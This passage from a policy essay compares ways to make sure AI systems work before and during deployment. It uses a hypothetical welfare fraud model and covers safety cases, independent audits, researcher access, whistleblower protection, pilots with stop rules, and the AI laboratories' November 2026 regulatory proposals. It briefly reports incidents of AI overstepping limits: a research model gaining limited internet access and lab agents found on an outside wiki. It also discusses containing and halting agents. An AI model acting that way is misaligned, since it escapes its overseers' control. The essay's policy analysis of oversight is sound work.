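Raji and colleagues object that much of the debate about AI assumes that deployed systems work. They studied 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused harm. Some of the products were meant to do the impossible, such as infer criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down in real conditions, or could not do what the seller claimed. The usual remedies, such as explaining a decision or balancing results between groups, are of little use if the decisions are wrong. Audits of hiring tools, for instance, checked selection rates but rarely examined whether the tool could identify good candidates.

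A product that doesn't work has no benefits for society to weigh against its harms. Raji and colleagues therefore want systems to be adequately assessed for whether they work, at a minimum, before mass use. This puts the burden on the provider, which knows the system best and profits from selling it.

Medical device regulators, for example, don't take performance for granted. Medicine's established evaluation methods are credited with making AI failures there unusually visible. But approval can be weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, since most of the AI devices the FDA has cleared have no registered clinical trial.

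A demand for proof is unreasonable if no feasible test could satisfy it, as with claims of one failure in a billion uses. The fraud model only has to meet a modest standard. If the agency requires at least 95% of accusations to be right, checking about 60 of them against payslips and finding no errors would be enough. The model in the example would probably get the first or second accusation wrong.

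However, the test result depends on who supplies the correct answers. If the provider tests the model on the agency's old files, where everyone who ignored a letter is listed as a fraudster, the model could pass by repeating old mistakes. A regulator should insist that the provider test the model against payslips, and test it again when the model or the kind of work people do changes.

A safety case is a more flexible form of proof, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the fraud model, the main claim might be that at most one accusation in 200 leads to a wrongful penalty. It would rest on the claims that at most 5% of accusations are wrong and that caseworkers who check payslips catch nine out of ten of those. A critic can then challenge the weakest claim, perhaps by asking how the caseworkers' success was measured. *Declare and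 Justify* (2024) similarly argues that developers of AI evaluations should state and defend the assumptions behind them.

OpenAI moved towards this approach after the Hugging Face incident. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard for them to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from OpenAI, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before public release. This is better than relying on a clean record,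 but the company still writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

### Records with independent checks

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares the present rules for AI laboratories to a law requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Walmart could comply by reporting an income figure, but nobody could check whether it was accurate. Similarly, there is no way to verify that laboratories follow their own safety plans. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up the alternative as "trust but verify".

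The benefits agency could verify the fraud model's accuracy with fairly little work and without waiting for claimants to complain. If inspectors drew 200 accusations at random each quarter and checked the payslips, they would find about 120 errors and could estimate the true error rate at between roughly 53% and 67%. At three hours per case, this would take 600 hours. The inspectors must choose the cases themselves and include people who never answered the letter.

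Caputo proposes "deference to audit", under which US courts would defer to an agency's use of AI if the agency had audited the system against set standards for quality, fairness and accuracy. This would give agencies a reason to arrange audits. One audit could support thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

Auditors can fail too, as New York's bias audits showed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded "assurance levels" that show what each audit can and cannot establish. It also calls for many more auditors, oversight of them, and clear liability rules.

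Giving researchers access would help find problems that auditors don't think to look for. University researchers exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model, and outsiders found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can already request data from the largest online platforms. A similar right for benefits software would let researchers compare accusations with payslips.

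Employees may know about a fault before any outsider. An engineer at the fraud model's provider could have noticed in testing that it mishandled lump sums, but would have risked their job by telling the agency. A dispute at OpenAI shows how unclear the limits on disclosure can be. In October 2026 the company confirmed firing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

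The researchers dispute this. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and their letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job.

OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A company can have good grounds to dismiss someone who discloses security weaknesses or customers' data. But other employees can't tell from this case what they may say to an evaluator, and the researchers fear it has discouraged open disagreement about safety. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that laboratories alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

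A law could reduce the uncertainty by stating that staff may always report a danger to regulators and appointed evaluators. A company that dismissed someone after such a report would have to justify the decision to an independent body, in confidence if necessary. California's SB 53 covers only frontier developers, so it would not help an engineer at another company who reports faulty fraud-detection software.

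### Limiting exposure

A regulator can also accept that nobody knows how reliable a system is and limit the damage it can do. The agency might start the fraud model in one district, have caseworkers check each of the first 100 accusations before sending a letter, and stop using the model if they find six errors. A model wrong 60% of the time would reach six errors after about ten cases. One wrong 10% of the time would have a 94% chance of reaching six within the first 100, and one wrong 2% of the time would have a 1.5% chance.

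The agency could also permanently limit the model to selecting cases for investigation, so that it never triggers a penalty. If a fault emerges later, a recall would mean freezing collections, reopening every case the faulty version had flagged, and repaying the money. That requires a log with version numbers. Raji and colleagues note that US regulators can already order recalls of cars and of consumer products that cause physical injury, but those powers don't cover software that wrongly demands money.

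AI laboratories use similar limits. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's existing rules required stronger safeguards at that threshold. OpenAI can also now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

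Stop rules work only if a warning arrives before the harm. *Declare and Justify* describes a common method in which evaluators look for simpler abilities that should appear before a dangerous one, and the developer stops when a model displays them. The method assumes a long enough gap between the warning and the danger. Pilots can also fail to give a warning. If few people in the first district receive lump-sum payments, the fraud model could pass its trial there and fail elsewhere. Limits also tend to weaken over time, because a caseworker with 200 files to clear may start confirming accusations without opening the payslips.

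### How the approaches compare

The table shows each approach applied to the fraud model, assuming the agency stops using the model once it learns the real error rate.

| Approach | Wrong accusations before the agency stops | Steps it repairs | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release, watch and correct | 6,000 a year, indefinitely | Recording | People who appeal |
| Proof before release | None if the test uses payslips; 6,000 a year if it uses old files | None, but it prevents the failure | Correct answers for the test |
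| Independent checks | About 1,500, in the first quarter | Noticing, tracing and reporting | Inspectors who choose the cases |
| Limited exposure | About six, all before any letter goes out | Noticing and acting | Caseworkers with time to check |

The agency can check 60 cases before release, 100 during the pilot and 200 a quarter afterwards, which would cost far less than wrongly accusing thousands of people.

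Regulators have fewer options for other systems. Neither tests nor audits can confirm that a hiring tool's rejections are sound, but a regulator could limit the tool to tasks that people can check. If an AI agent might break into other companies' systems, a recall cannot undo a disaster, so containing the agent and stopping it early matter most, with outsiders checking that both measures work.

### The proposals of November 2026

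Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would combine several of these approaches in law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators based inside laboratories, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development (Amodei, 2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases.

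The proposal for resident evaluators addresses a weakness in written reports. Amodei conceded in an earlier essay that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator inside OpenAI in June could have asked why the test continued after the alarm, which the outside review in August did not cover. Anthropic has begun to host evaluators, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes their access as permanent. Without a law, though, a company can withdraw such access or never offer it.

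On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. Their proposal combines a stop rule with proof in advance, but somebody still has to define the limits and judge the proof. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem with an earlier OpenAI proposal. It found that OpenAI had specified how its scheme would override other laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the scheme would depend on.

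Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that big laboratories can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A €500,000 outside audit equals 0.005% of annual sales for a company that sells €10 billion a year, but 25% for one that sells €2 million.

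A rule can benefit large companies and still protect the public, so the charge that the plan favors them doesn't settle whether it would work. But the charge is a good reason to keep those companies from writing the details. Even Noah (2026), who supports regulation, warns in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The two sides may also be closer than they appear. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare small companies that don't work at the frontier. Sacks wrote in October that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which would eventually include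 many start-ups. A revenue threshold like California's would address much of that objection. However, safety advocates point out that small models can also be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

No threshold based on computing power would cover a system like MIDAS. Raji and colleagues cite research that found that many "intelligent" systems in public agencies are simple models built from hand-written rules. For such systems, a regulator could base the duties on how many people a decision affects, how badly it can hurt them and how likely they are to contest it. The public body that uses the software could pay for the checks, so a small provider would not need to fund an audit for each customer.

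Checks also expose private information. Inspectors of the fraud model need to see claimants' earnings, but only for the 200 people in each sample, and they can work on the agency's premises without taking copies. The provider's trade secrets need little protection, because inspectors can compare accusations with payslips without seeing any code. A laboratory has more to lose if an evaluator reads its training methods, so it can reasonably require confidentiality about them. The evaluator must still be free to publish a conclusion and to disclose whether the laboratory removed anything important.

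### What makes a record lead to action

Organisations sometimes carry on despite clear evidence of failure, and more detailed logs would not have changed the decisions in two cases that Raji and colleagues describe. A facial recognition programme at New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority went ahead after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. Indiana's governor persisted with an automated welfare system, under a $1.4 billion contract, after it had increased denials by 54%.

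Fixing a threshold in advance makes such results harder to explain away. If the benefits agency finds that 8% of accusations are wrong and has never set a limit, its managers can argue that 8% is acceptable. The limit also has to allow for chance. If the agency suspends the model whenever a quarterly sample of 200 contains more than ten errors, a model with a true error rate of exactly 5% would fail about 40% of the time. Raising the limit to 15 errors would cut that risk to under 5%, but a model that is wrong 10% of the time would then pass about once in seven samples. Someone has to decide how to balance these two risks before seeing the results. For frontier AI there is often no agreed limit to apply, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists how much risk to accept as an unsolved problem.

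A named person must also have the power to stop the system. At the benefits agency, that person should not be the manager whose bonus depends on how much money the model recovers, and a deputy should have the same power at weekends. The contract with the provider should let the agency suspend the model without a penalty. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began writing rules on who can stop its own tests.

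Finally, an authority needs enough staff to read what it receives. Reading the crash filings that NHTSA expects in a year would occupy about six full-time employees at one hour per filing, not counting any investigations. Caputo notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact, while the government was cutting its expert workforce. Reviewing the high-impact uses would occupy about 22 people for a year if each review took one person two weeks.

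An authority without those people can still restrict a system's use when it receives no evidence that the system is reliable. It could allow the benefits agency to send penalty letters only for the three months after an independent sample meets the limit. If nobody checks the payslips or sends in the result, the agency would have to stop sending letters when the three months end.
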